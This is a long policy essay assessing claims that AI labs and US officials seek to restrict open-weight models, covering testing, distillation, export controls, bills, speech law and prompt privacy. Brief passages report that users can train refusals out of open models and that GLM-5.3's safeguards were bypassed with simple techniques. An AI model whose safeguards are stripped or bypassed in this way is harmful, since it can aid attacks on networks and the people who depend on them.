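Anthropic's critics mostly accept that it hasn't asked for a ban on open-weight models, but they accuse it of asking for something with much the same effect. Masnick's headline says it just wants to ban "everything that makes them good". Iaso (2026) argues in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* that advocating what amounts to a ban is advocating a ban.

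Their charge is most convincing when it comes to testing. Suppose a regulator finds that a closed model and an open one could each help an amateur break into a power company's network. The closed model's developer can add filters, watch for suspicious accounts, limit the dangerous features to customers it has checked, and pass on the second try. The open model's developer can train it to refuse, but users can train the refusals away. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report by *MIT Technology Review*, says researchers have found this surprisingly easy. A serious test would have to assume that users will do it. Under the same rule that let the closed model through, the open model could then be released only if its developer could remove the ability itself without ruining the model.

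The effect on open models also depends on whether the threshold moves. If regulators fix it at a set level of hacking skill, more open models will cross it every year as the technology improves, and eventually nearly every useful one might. If they raise it as defences get better, the release of open models would only be somewhat delayed. Amodei's phrase "sufficiently capable" could mean either.

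Rules against distillation could work in a similar way. Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as intellectual property theft might restrict even independently built models. A developer could find it hard to prove that it hadn't distilled another model, because the web is full of chatbot-written text, and a new model trained on that text may sound like Claude even if nobody set out to copy it.

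Chip controls would also reduce the supply of open-weight models, and Amodei's words support his critics on this point. He writes that "hampering the training" of models beyond the reach of American law would also help with his worry about misuse. He evidently sees fewer powerful Chinese models as a benefit, and most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

Closed labs would gain from all of this, because each capable open model that isn't released leaves customers with fewer alternatives to Claude or ChatGPT. David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, calls Anthropic's strategy regulatory capture, meaning that the company uses fear of AI to win rules that it can easily meet and its competitors can't. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Sacks predicts models would wait in long queues for approval while China's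 developers went ahead.

More neutral observers see a similar danger without alleging a plot. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's concerns about cybersecurity credible, but thinks that restricting access may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers. It suggests regulating what a model can do rather than openness itself. Amodei says he wants the same, but agreeing on that principle settles little until someone decides how capable a model must be before it is regulated.

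### The reply to the critics

Amodei answered the capture charge in August, saying Anthropic tries "very hard" to design proposals that slow down the frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has backed exempt companies with revenue or developers with training spending below a certain amount. He also said he favours rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks.

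The exemptions are a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush startups. They are less helpful to Gladstein's dissident, who needs a model that can run an agent, whatever the size of its developer. If capable models must pass a test that published weights can't, she gains little from a university being free to publish a weaker model.

Amodei also said that open models only partly reduce the concentration of power in AI, because people still need a great deal of computing power to train and run them. This bears on Gladstein's hope of moving power from corporations to the public. The largest models do need that much computing power. Smaller ones can run on a laptop, but the companies with the most chips will still train the new models.

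Kahn thinks Sacks exaggerates how much regulation harms competition. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, even though they must follow plenty of rules that big chains probably find easier to meet. The comparison is fair on cost, but an inspector can return to a restaurant later and close it if something is wrong, whereas nobody can recall published weights. A regulator gets only one chance to decide whether an open model can be released, so it will probably be stricter with open models than with closed ones, even if it doesn't mean to favour anyone.

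Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests judging open releases in tiers. Evaluators would assess a model's capabilities, then decide whether it is safe to release under current conditions. The threshold could then move as defences improve, which would remove one of the main ways that testing could turn into a ban.

A developer can test a powerful open model and still publish it soon afterwards. The best real example so far is the Chinese lab Z.ai. On 14 August it said that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the lab would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai tested the model with security partners it had vetted, then released the weights under a permissive licence.

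But Z.ai was judging its own model, and no outsider could refuse permission. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reported that attackers could bypass the model's safeguards with simple techniques. It concluded that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful protection against misuse, but added that defenders could also benefit from it. A regulator that shared this view might well have blocked the release of the weights. Mandatory testing could mean a delay of two weeks or no release at all, depending on who runs the test and what they require.

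The evidence on motive is mixed. Banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would be the simplest way to protect Anthropic's sales, but Amodei opposes a ban and says himself that it would shield American AI companies from competition. A company that cared only about market share would probably have stayed quiet or asked for the ban. However, every measure he does support would also tend to help Anthropic commercially. The Stimson Center, which thinks Anthropic's restrictions concentrate power, still doubts that the company acts out of malice. Regulatory capture doesn't require bad motives, though, since people can sincerely support a rule that also benefits them financially.

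### What the companies have released

The companies' own releases are harder evidence than their statements. The table covers the four that matter most to the charge.

| Company | July letter | Open-weight models, 2025–26 | Kept closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed within days | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | The leading GPT models |
| Google | Signed within days | Gemma models | Gemini |
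| Meta | Among the first 25 | Llama 4, Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark, though Meta has promised the weights of version 1.2 |
| Anthropic | Did not sign | None known | All Claude models |

**OpenAI** released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 (Fortune, 2025). The smaller one needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on many laptops. The Decoder reports that the larger one performed close to o4-mini, a compact model that OpenAI was already selling. OpenAI kept its strongest models for paying customers.

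OpenAI's statements since then have been mixed. Shortly before the July letter, a spokesperson told Axios that OpenAI saw open source as part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework that the company hadn't spelled out. The spokesperson also said that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness". OpenAI nevertheless warned against distillation, as Anthropic did. In August, weeks after the company signed the letter, its president Greg Brockman predicted a surge in cyber threats from open models, according to *OpenAI призналась*, a Russian news report by Darth Sahara (2026).

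OpenAI's views are therefore much closer to Anthropic's than the list of signatories implies. The clearest difference is that OpenAI seems content with lighter rules. In July it endorsed a Massachusetts safety bill that left out the twice-yearly independent tests included in the version Anthropic had supported.

Gladstein has the least reason to complain about **Google**, which has kept publishing its Gemma models while keeping Gemini closed. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* compares the newest generation, Gemma 4, with small open models from Meta and Alibaba. Google hesitated over the letter, but that is weak evidence of hostility to open weights, since the company regularly gives away usable models.

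**Meta** was the best-known American champion of open weights when it released its Llama models, including Llama 4 in April 2025. It then seemed to give up on openness, and offered Muse Spark only through its own service. But on 10 August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion weights, under a licence that lets people use and modify it freely. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends the model for personal assistants and other agents where privacy matters. Muse Glimmer is about as close as any large American company has come to building what Gladstein wants.

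Meta's reasons seem to be commercial. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* notes that the cost of running AI had surged and that businesses wanted more control over their models. Mark Zuckerberg also promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a larger model, but Meta had not released them by late August, according to Arkolith's *Meta's Muse Glimmer Puts Local AI Agents Back in Play*. Meta has gone from open to closed and back within about a year, and it could easily do so again.

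**Anthropic** had released no open-weight models by the time of Amodei's post, as Masnick pointed out. Amodei calls harmless open models a public good, and Anthropic could presumably provide some. It sells small, cheap models as well as large ones, and releasing an old one would hardly threaten its business. Its silence about doing so is the best evidence that its caution isn't only about danger. It has at least done some research with the firm AE Studio on training models in modules, which Amodei hopes could make open weights safer.

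Anthropic has also depended on permission that someone else could withdraw. In June, the US government forced its Fable 5 model offline, and its customers lost access too. In *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, Constantin (2026) points out that the company's argument against that decision was much the same as the case for open weights, which it then declined to sign.

All four companies keep their strongest models closed, or did when they last announced their plans. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects to labs citing uncertain risks to justify the gap between open and closed models, because that gap leaves users dependent on a few firms. In October, *Media Monitor* reported that the top eight models on one independent ranking were all closed, but that open models were only a few months behind. Chinese labs have done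 the most to keep the gap that small.

### What "stop" would have to mean

OpenAI, Google and Meta have signed a letter opposing a ban on open-weight models, and Amodei has rejected a ban in writing. If Gladstein means that the top companies are asking for a ban, he is wrong. His use of the plural "companies" is also misleading, since most major AI companies oppose a ban, as he does.

If he means that they support rules that could keep capable open models from appearing, he is largely right about Anthropic, whose proposals on testing, distillation and chips would each tend to do this. He is partly right about OpenAI, which has given the same warnings but has been vague about what it wants. Little evidence supports the charge against Google, and Meta's conduct since August counts against it.

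How much such rules would hurt activists depends on the threshold. An agent needs to write code to build a website, and a model that writes code very well tends to be good at finding flaws in it too. A strict test for hacking skill could therefore cover the models that activists most want. If the test covered only the few strongest models at any time, activists would have to use slightly older ones. Gladstein already called open-weight models good enough for activists' work in his earlier essay on AI agents.

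All four companies also hold open weights back in a weaker sense, by not giving away their best models. Critics can fairly call this ungenerous, but keeping a model closed doesn't prevent other developers from publishing theirs.

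## What US officials have done and what a restriction could reach

Gladstein also accuses US officials of opposing open-weight models. Some officials have tried to restrict these models, almost always Chinese ones, but others in the same administration have usually blocked these attempts. The government's most abrupt action against AI models in 2026 targeted two closed ones, and supporters of open weights now cite it as a reason not to depend on closed models.

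### The June withdrawal

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, explains that the requirement also covered foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Two weeks later it got limited permission to release Mythos 5, according to Kitson (2026), in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*. Fable 5 stayed offline for nearly three weeks.

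Anthropic's customers never had the weights, so the department had to treat using a model as exporting it. The order worked immediately because Anthropic could switch off every copy in use.

An order like this wouldn't have affected an activist running a model locally, and one using a hosted open-weight model could have switched to a host in another country. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) reported in July that the restrictions were speeding up businesses' interest in open models.

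The withdrawal is good evidence that people can lose a closed model overnight through no fault of their own. But it was short and covered only two models, so customers could go back to an older one while they waited. Open weights protect users from such an order only after the weights are released. If Anthropic had been about to publish Fable 5's weights, the same order would have stopped it, because putting a file on the open internet gives foreigners access to it.

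### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Officials had already considered restricting Chinese open models in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four plans:

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that others need a licence to supply with American technology.
- It also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains.
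- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory that would have discouraged companies from using Chinese models.
- The White House considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.

Officials who didn't want regulation to stifle innovation killed all four. By July 2026 some of these officials had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan. On 8 July, Cooper (2026) cited a CNBC report that the government wanted to restrict companies' use of Chinese AI. The push therefore began before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, but the new model made it more urgent. According to Lawfare, three independent rankings placed Kimi K3 third, second and first, although Moonshot said it still trailed the best closed models. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July (Sharma, 2026, *Open-Weight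 Diplomacy*).

On 20 July Axios reported signs that the administration could ban the most advanced Chinese models. Its sources mostly described less formal measures, with officials using procurement rules, Entity List threats and public pressure to get American companies to drop the models. One source said that leading AI labs or their allies had come to the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. That claim supports Gladstein's charge against the companies more directly than anything they have said in public, but it comes from one unnamed person. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said he had not taken part in any talks with the administration about banning Chinese open models.

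Within days, senior officials had settled on a position that distinguished open weights from theft. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, said that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role in this open innovation ecosystem" but that large-scale, covert copying of American models was unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would consider sanctions and the Entity List for Chinese companies that copied models this way. Stan reported that a White House official also accused Moonshot of building K3 with banned Nvidia chips, which Nvidia's chief disputed.

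The security case against K3 itself was fairly weak at the time. British and American government testers had just found that its hacking abilities were significantly below those of other frontier models. US officials mainly complained that Moonshot had stolen American work and was using it to undercut American companies. Someone can believe that and still support open weights, but any penalty would fall on a lab whose models activists can download.

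### The August exemption

In June Trump signed an executive order calling for a framework for the government to test powerful models before release. On 4 August the Wall Street Journal reported that open models made by US companies would be exempt. Ramkumar (2026) writes in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Developers can choose whether to submit these models, but industry executives thought it would be risky not to.

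The White House has not published the framework, so outsiders know it only through people who attended the briefings. Several outlets have reported the same exemption, however, including Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) also reports that the exemption covers foreign open models as well as American ones, and that nothing in the framework restricts open models once developers have released them. Including foreign models makes little practical difference, since Chinese labs were unlikely to volunteer for an American review.

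The exemption is the best evidence against Gladstein's charge. The administration asked the developers of the strongest closed models to wait up to 30 days before release, but it let the developers of open ones publish whenever they liked. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), thought the administration seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

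The exemption for open-weight models may not last. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials at the same 4 August meeting told companies they were considering extending the framework to these models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* makes a reasonable argument for doing so. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so a check before release matters most for the models the framework exempts.

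### From warnings to disclosure

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Their advisory was only a warning, and companies remained free to use the models. Members of Congress introduced a bill that month to promote American open models. By mid-October the government had put no Chinese lab on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). In Zhou's view, Washington was relying instead on technical defences, procurement bans and support for American competitors.

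In November officials were discussing an even milder measure. Reuters reported on the 18th that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. The Jerusalem Post ran the story as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose that Alibaba's Qwen powers its customer service agent. Airbnb replied that it mostly uses American models and runs the few Chinese ones only through approved providers in the United States. Reuters couldn't tell whether the plan was gaining support, and said officials had not yet punished or restricted Chinese AI companies.

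Two days later, two Republican committee chairmen in the House issued the harshest official report of the year. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China had spent seven months investigating why companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models. The chairmen compare these models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove from American networks. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen call companies' use of the models alarming and warn against it.

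Yet the chairmen's first recommendation is to "Build the American Alternative", by which they mean more open-weight models made by Americans. The others concern finding out which models companies run, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit distillation, and working with allies. The chairmen also accept that companies have an ordinary reason for choosing Chinese models: no American open-weight model competes at the price and performance they want.

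Gladstein is therefore wrong if he means that the US government opposes open weights in general. He is right that many officials want people to stop using Chinese ones, which matters to activists because, as Chan says, many of the best open models are Chinese. If officials succeed before American developers catch up, activists could have fewer good models.

### The bills before Congress

Congress could go further than the White House. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which was law as of 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones.

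| Proposal | Main provisions | Likely effect on open-weight releases |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Rep. Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Probably the lightest, though the government could still block a model |
| MONITOR Act, Sen. Adam Schiff | Approval before release of an advanced model | A developer refused approval could not publish the weights |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Developers might fear paying for what other people's copies do |

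The effects in the last column assume that Congress doesn't adopt the White House's exemption for open models. Without an exemption, the same rules would probably be harder on open models than on closed ones, because a regulator can't undo a mistaken approval once the weights are public.

Liability could also discourage open releases. Suppose Meta publishes a model, a stranger fine-tunes it, and the altered model, running as an agent, wipes a hospital's records. Meta couldn't have foreseen this or fixed the stranger's copy. If it might still have to pay, its lawyers would probably advise it to keep the next model closed. If liability passed to whoever altered the model, Meta would face much less risk. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so it wouldn't affect releases soon.

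### What each restriction would do to the dissident

Suppose Gladstein's dissident is in Iran and wants to run a small model on her laptop and sometimes a larger one on someone else's server. US law can't do much to her directly, so a restriction would have to work through the companies she relies on for access to the models. With or without a new rule, she would also have to get past Iran's internet controls and existing US sanctions.

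| Restriction | Whom it would bind | Could she still download a model? | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on business use | American companies | Yes | American services would have to drop the banned models |
| Ban on hosting | Cloud companies and perhaps download sites | Yes, but perhaps only from foreign sites or other users | She would need a foreign host |
| Licensing before release | Developers within reach of American law | Yes, older models and foreign ones | The same choice |
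| Export controls on weights | American developers and download sites | Existing copies and foreign models | American hosts might have to refuse her |
| Export controls on chips | Chip sellers and data centres | Yes, but fewer new Chinese models | The same choice |

**A ban on business use** would mainly apply to companies like Airbnb and would not affect her download. It could still affect her indirectly, because some services that run open-weight models privately for activists are American businesses. Without an exemption, they would have to replace any Chinese models they offered. Brookings opposes a ban for different reasons, arguing that it would reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares a ban to the heavy US tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices.

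**A ban on hosting** could stop cloud companies from running certain models. The 2025 plan to make hosts guarantee security would probably have had this effect without being called a ban, since no host can guarantee that a model will never cause a breach. A broader ban could also make Hugging Face remove the files. Tech Policy Press argues that this would work better than people think, because most users get weights from Hugging Face or run them on Amazon, Google or Microsoft servers, all of which American law can reach.

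The argument is sound for very large models. Kimi K3 needs a data centre, so the dissident would have to find a host outside the United States. But a model with 30 billion weights, compressed to half a byte per weight, takes up 15 gigabytes and would fit on a cheap memory stick. She could get it from a Chinese download site, a file-sharing network or a friend.

She would then need to know that nobody had tampered with the copy. Developers can publish a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file and that changes if the file does. If she gets the hash from a source she trusts, she can check her copy against it. This step is easy to skip, and a government that wanted to trap activists could offer them a doctored model.

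**Licensing before release** would mainly bind American developers. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes requiring every model, including Chinese ones, to pass safety tests before entering the American market. This could keep a failing model out of American businesses, but it wouldn't prevent Moonshot from publishing one in China. The dissident, who is outside the American market, could still download it. If the tests stopped American developers from publishing, though, she would be left with Chinese models and old American ones. Licensing could therefore make activists more dependent on China, as the House chairmen fear American companies will become.

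**Export controls on weights** are the only measures here that would apply to her because of where she lives. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule required licences to export the weights of some powerful closed models but excluded published weights, as *The open weight paradox* recounts. The government never enforced the rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and formally did so this November.

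If a future rule dropped the exclusion, developers would have to check who was downloading their models. Another article in Just Security says this would destroy "the core of open access". A woman in Iran would almost certainly fail the check, and she might not want to identify herself, for her own safety. Such a rule would probably do the most damage to Gladstein's cause, because an American developer that obeyed it couldn't post its weights online for anyone to download.

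The Entity List limits what others may supply to a foreign company, but doesn't by itself stop that company from giving something away. Axios reported that a listing would effectively cut off American access to a lab's models. That may be true for companies that worry about the legal risk, but Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is on the list and has still released GLM-5.3 as a free download. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the US standards agency NIST judged that model the most capable at hacking of any open-weight model so far.

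**Export controls on chips** would affect Gladstein's dissident more slowly. Khawam argues that once weights are public, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints, and computing power is an obvious one. The Commerce Department's November rule restricts supplies to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, including Thailand, another country Gladstein suggests for her. The rule doesn't cover ordinary laptops and wouldn't affect models already available to download, but Chinese labs might train fewer strong models for people to download later.

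### Whether weights are speech

An American developer that wanted to publish weights against the government's wishes would probably invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

The closest precedents concern computer programs. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning is harder to apply to weights, because nobody can learn what a developer thinks by reading billions of numbers. A developer could answer that it publishes weights so that researchers can study them, as scientists publish data.

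Convincing a court that code is speech might not be enough to defeat a restriction. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order barring a magazine from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the government was regulating what the program did and not the ideas in it. A court could apply the same reasoning to a model that helps people break into networks, though it would be harder to apply to one that drafts press releases.

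Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly and to go to court if they wanted to block a film. Under similar rules, a regulator couldn't block an open model simply by delaying a decision on its application.

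The First Amendment wouldn't protect Moonshot or the dissident, because both are foreign and abroad. It might protect Americans who want a Chinese model. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. One plaintiff had been sent the *Peking Review*. A court might treat a ban on downloading Qwen the same way, or it might decide that working software is too different from a magazine for the precedent to apply.

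### Why no law can recall published weights

If the government wins in court and orders an American developer to take its model down, the developer can delete its own files and Hugging Face can remove its page. But neither can delete the copies on other people's disks, many of them in countries where the order has no force. The developer also can't send out a fix that everyone has to install. The *Corley* ruling had a similar limit, since the DVD program stayed easy to find after the magazine lost.

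Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, reports that downloadable weights could make an outright American ban nearly impossible to enforce. Tech Policy Press compares this objection to the claim that gun laws disarm only people who obey them, and replies that laws can do a lot of good without catching everyone. A ban could keep a dangerous model out of most American companies and off the big cloud services, and deter casual users. It would have much less effect on people abroad who already have the file and run it offline, who could include both dissidents in Iran and the police looking for them.

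## Who can read an activist's prompts

Gladstein's case against closed models in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* is mostly about privacy. But the larger open-weight models usually run on a company's servers too, where a government, a rogue employee or a spy could get users' prompts.

Suppose the dissident wants a plan for tomorrow's march, and her prompt names the people who will lead it. She could send it to ChatGPT, to a company that hosts an open-weight model on ordinary hardware, or to a host that uses protected hardware. She could also run a model on her own computer without sending the prompt to anyone.

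| Route | Who can read the prompt | What somebody keeps | What a court order could get | What an insider or intruder could get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, ordinary service | The developer | Chats and account details, usually until she deletes them and sometimes longer | Both | Both, with enough access |
| Ordinary host of an open-weight model | The host, and any reseller or router on the way | Depends on each company's policy, and on whether it follows the policy | Whatever any of them kept | Prompts as they arrive, even if nobody stores them |
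| Host with protected hardware | Only the code on the protected machine, if the protection works | Account, payment and connection records | Those records, but not readable prompts | The prompt, if the setup has a flaw |
| Local model | Anyone who can get into her laptop | Whatever her software saves, until she deletes it | The laptop | Everything on it, through spyware or an unlocked screen |

### What governments get from OpenAI and Anthropic

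ChatGPT normally saves each conversation, so a government with a search warrant could get the march plan along with everything else the dissident has asked from the same account. Deleting the chat helps only if she does it before the company preserves or hands over the data. In the United States, an agency can ask a company to preserve an account's data for 90 days while the agency obtains the legal papers needed to see it. Anthropic received seven such requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025.

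Both companies publish counts of the requests they get. They separate requests for content, meaning prompts, answers and uploaded files, from requests for other data, such as a user's name, email address and payment details.

| Company and period | Requests for content | Led to disclosure | Requests for other data | Led to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 13 | 10 | 57 | 43 |
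| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 75 | 62 | 224 | 146 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 146 | Not on the summary page | 620 | Not on the summary page |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 7 |

The 2026 counts come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. Requests for content nearly doubled in half a year, to about eleven times the 13 that OpenAI received in late 2024. The numbers are still tiny for a service as large as ChatGPT. But when governments asked for someone's chats in the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed at least some data in 83% of cases, affecting 84 accounts. It agreed to only one out of ten emergency requests, in which police say that somebody's life is in danger and ask for data without the usual paperwork.

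These figures leave out US national security requests, which the law lets companies report only in broad ranges. OpenAI received between 0 and 249 of them in the second half of 2025. Anthropic, which reports them a year late, reported 0 to 99 for 2024. OpenAI (2026) also answers valid subpoenas in civil cases, so a company that sued an activist might be able to get her chats.

Neither company breaks its main figures down by country. This is a problem for Gladstein, who cites OpenAI's transparency page as evidence that big AI companies comply with governments "in order to stay in business in some countries". OpenAI's figures show that governments make requests and that it often complies, but not that any request came from an authoritarian government or that OpenAI ever complied to protect its business. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* gives the only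 geographical detail, which is that authorities in EU countries sent the company no orders under that act in 2025. European police could still have made requests under other laws.

The companies' written policies would rule out the most obvious abuses. OpenAI (2026) promises to disclose data only in an emergency or in response to valid legal process consistent with international human rights norms. Anthropic also requires valid legal process, and tells users about a request unless it believes the law forbids this or the case is an emergency. An Iranian order to hand over a dissident's march plan would plainly fail OpenAI's test, and Iran has little leverage over an American company. India, where Gladstein also imagines his dissident, has far more leverage because OpenAI and Anthropic both want Indian customers.

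The legal route is probably most dangerous for activists in the United States, where courts have direct power over both companies. Lee (2026), in *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models*, gives an example of a question that could get someone into trouble. Lee asked a chatbot to find websites that let people search a leaked database with details of about 41,000 US Department of Homeland Security employees. If Lee had asked ChatGPT, a prosecutor with a warrant could have read the question.

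Staff at AI companies also look at some chats without a government request. In February 2026 OpenAI described what a user associated with Chinese law enforcement had typed into ChatGPT, including requests to edit status reports on covert influence operations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw this activity as part of a large, sustained effort to suppress dissent. The company's access to chats helped dissidents here by exposing people working against them, but an employee who can read a Chinese official's chats can presumably read a dissident's too. Anthropic also monitors use on a large scale. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, for reasons ranging from misuse to living in a country it doesn't serve.

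Gladstein doesn't name anyone whose chatbot records a government has used against them. One or two cases would make his argument much stronger, but their absence is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. The companies publish totals, not the names or occupations of the people affected, and the law sometimes forbids them to tell the user. If a spy copied the chats, the company might not know.

### Moore's test of ordinary hosts

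If the dissident sends her prompt to an ordinary host of an open-weight model, OpenAI never sees it, but the host can read it. Many people reach hosts through OpenRouter, and some of those hosts pass requests on to other companies. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that each company along the way can read the whole prompt and answer.

Many hosts offer "zero data retention", a promise not to routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. This would help protect customers against court orders, because a host can't hand over what it no longer has. Until recently, though, customers mostly had to take the promise on trust.

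HD Moore, chief research officer at the security company Dragos and creator of the hacking tool Metasploit, tested it. Moore published the results in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026) on 19 November. From July to November, Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a web link and login details that appeared nowhere else. Some of the login details were working keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service, where Dragos logged every action. When somebody used a key, the team could tell which prompt it came from and which model, host and privacy setting the team had used for that prompt.

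The team also mapped the routes that prompts took, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*. Each request included an image link, and any system that fetched the image revealed its address. Some requests were slightly broken on purpose, because each company on a route tends to wrap the next company's error message in its own. The researchers traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred of them included a system they couldn't identify.

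They found three kinds of leak.

Attackers were stealing prompts from three hosts, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest theft dates from mid-July. In the largest case, the attackers took every request the team sent to one host during a few short periods in late October, and tried some of the keys in those requests within hours. The host had rejected some of the stolen requests before they reached a model, so Dragos infers that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived. If so, deleting the requests afterwards would not have protected them. At the other two hosts, some of the stolen requests carried the zero-retention setting. Moore says in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) that a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker already has access.

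On one marketplace for AI services, requests go to the reseller with the lowest price. Some resellers, apparently individuals working from home, turned on logging and read the requests they received. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed them in by hand to try to log in to Dragos's test servers. Dragos also found a router quietly sending some of its traffic to this marketplace, so some customers' requests may have gone there without the customers choosing it.

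A Chinese AI lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts the team sent to the lab's models, including about two-thirds of those marked as zero retention or no data collection. This also happened when the team used the models through American hosts that resold them. Twenty-four days after the team sent one prompt, somebody posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link.

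KBY Technologies infers from the Feishu incident that someone was reading a stored copy of the full prompt, but a log that kept only the links could also explain it. Dragos hasn't named the lab, but the Chinese developer MiniMax has since described such a log. MiniMax says its security system extracted and stored links from some requests and automatically opened some of them, even when the requests were marked as zero retention. It says that it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached outsiders, and that it has switched the system off where it has confirmed the problem. Even a log of links could hurt an activist. If the dissident pastes in a private link to a shared list of volunteers, whoever opens it may get the whole list.

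According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the company then removed three providers and stopped treating 125 endpoints (each a particular model on a particular host) as zero-retention. OpenRouter is adapting Moore's method to run its own checks, and says the findings showed no breach of its own systems. It also links to notices from hosts, including one from Together about leaked prompts from June and July. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether the three removed providers are the three that attackers broke into.

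The test detects only people or software that take the bait. A key to a cloud account attracts criminals, who can use it to run things at somebody else's expense. An intelligence service looking for the names of march leaders would have no reason to touch it, and could read every prompt without Dragos noticing. Moore's results are therefore a minimum, and could be far below the true figure for the kind of spying Gladstein fears. But a system that opens a link isn't necessarily passing the prompt to a person, and some of what Dragos recorded was probably automatic scanning. Large American providers also returned to open links after a request.

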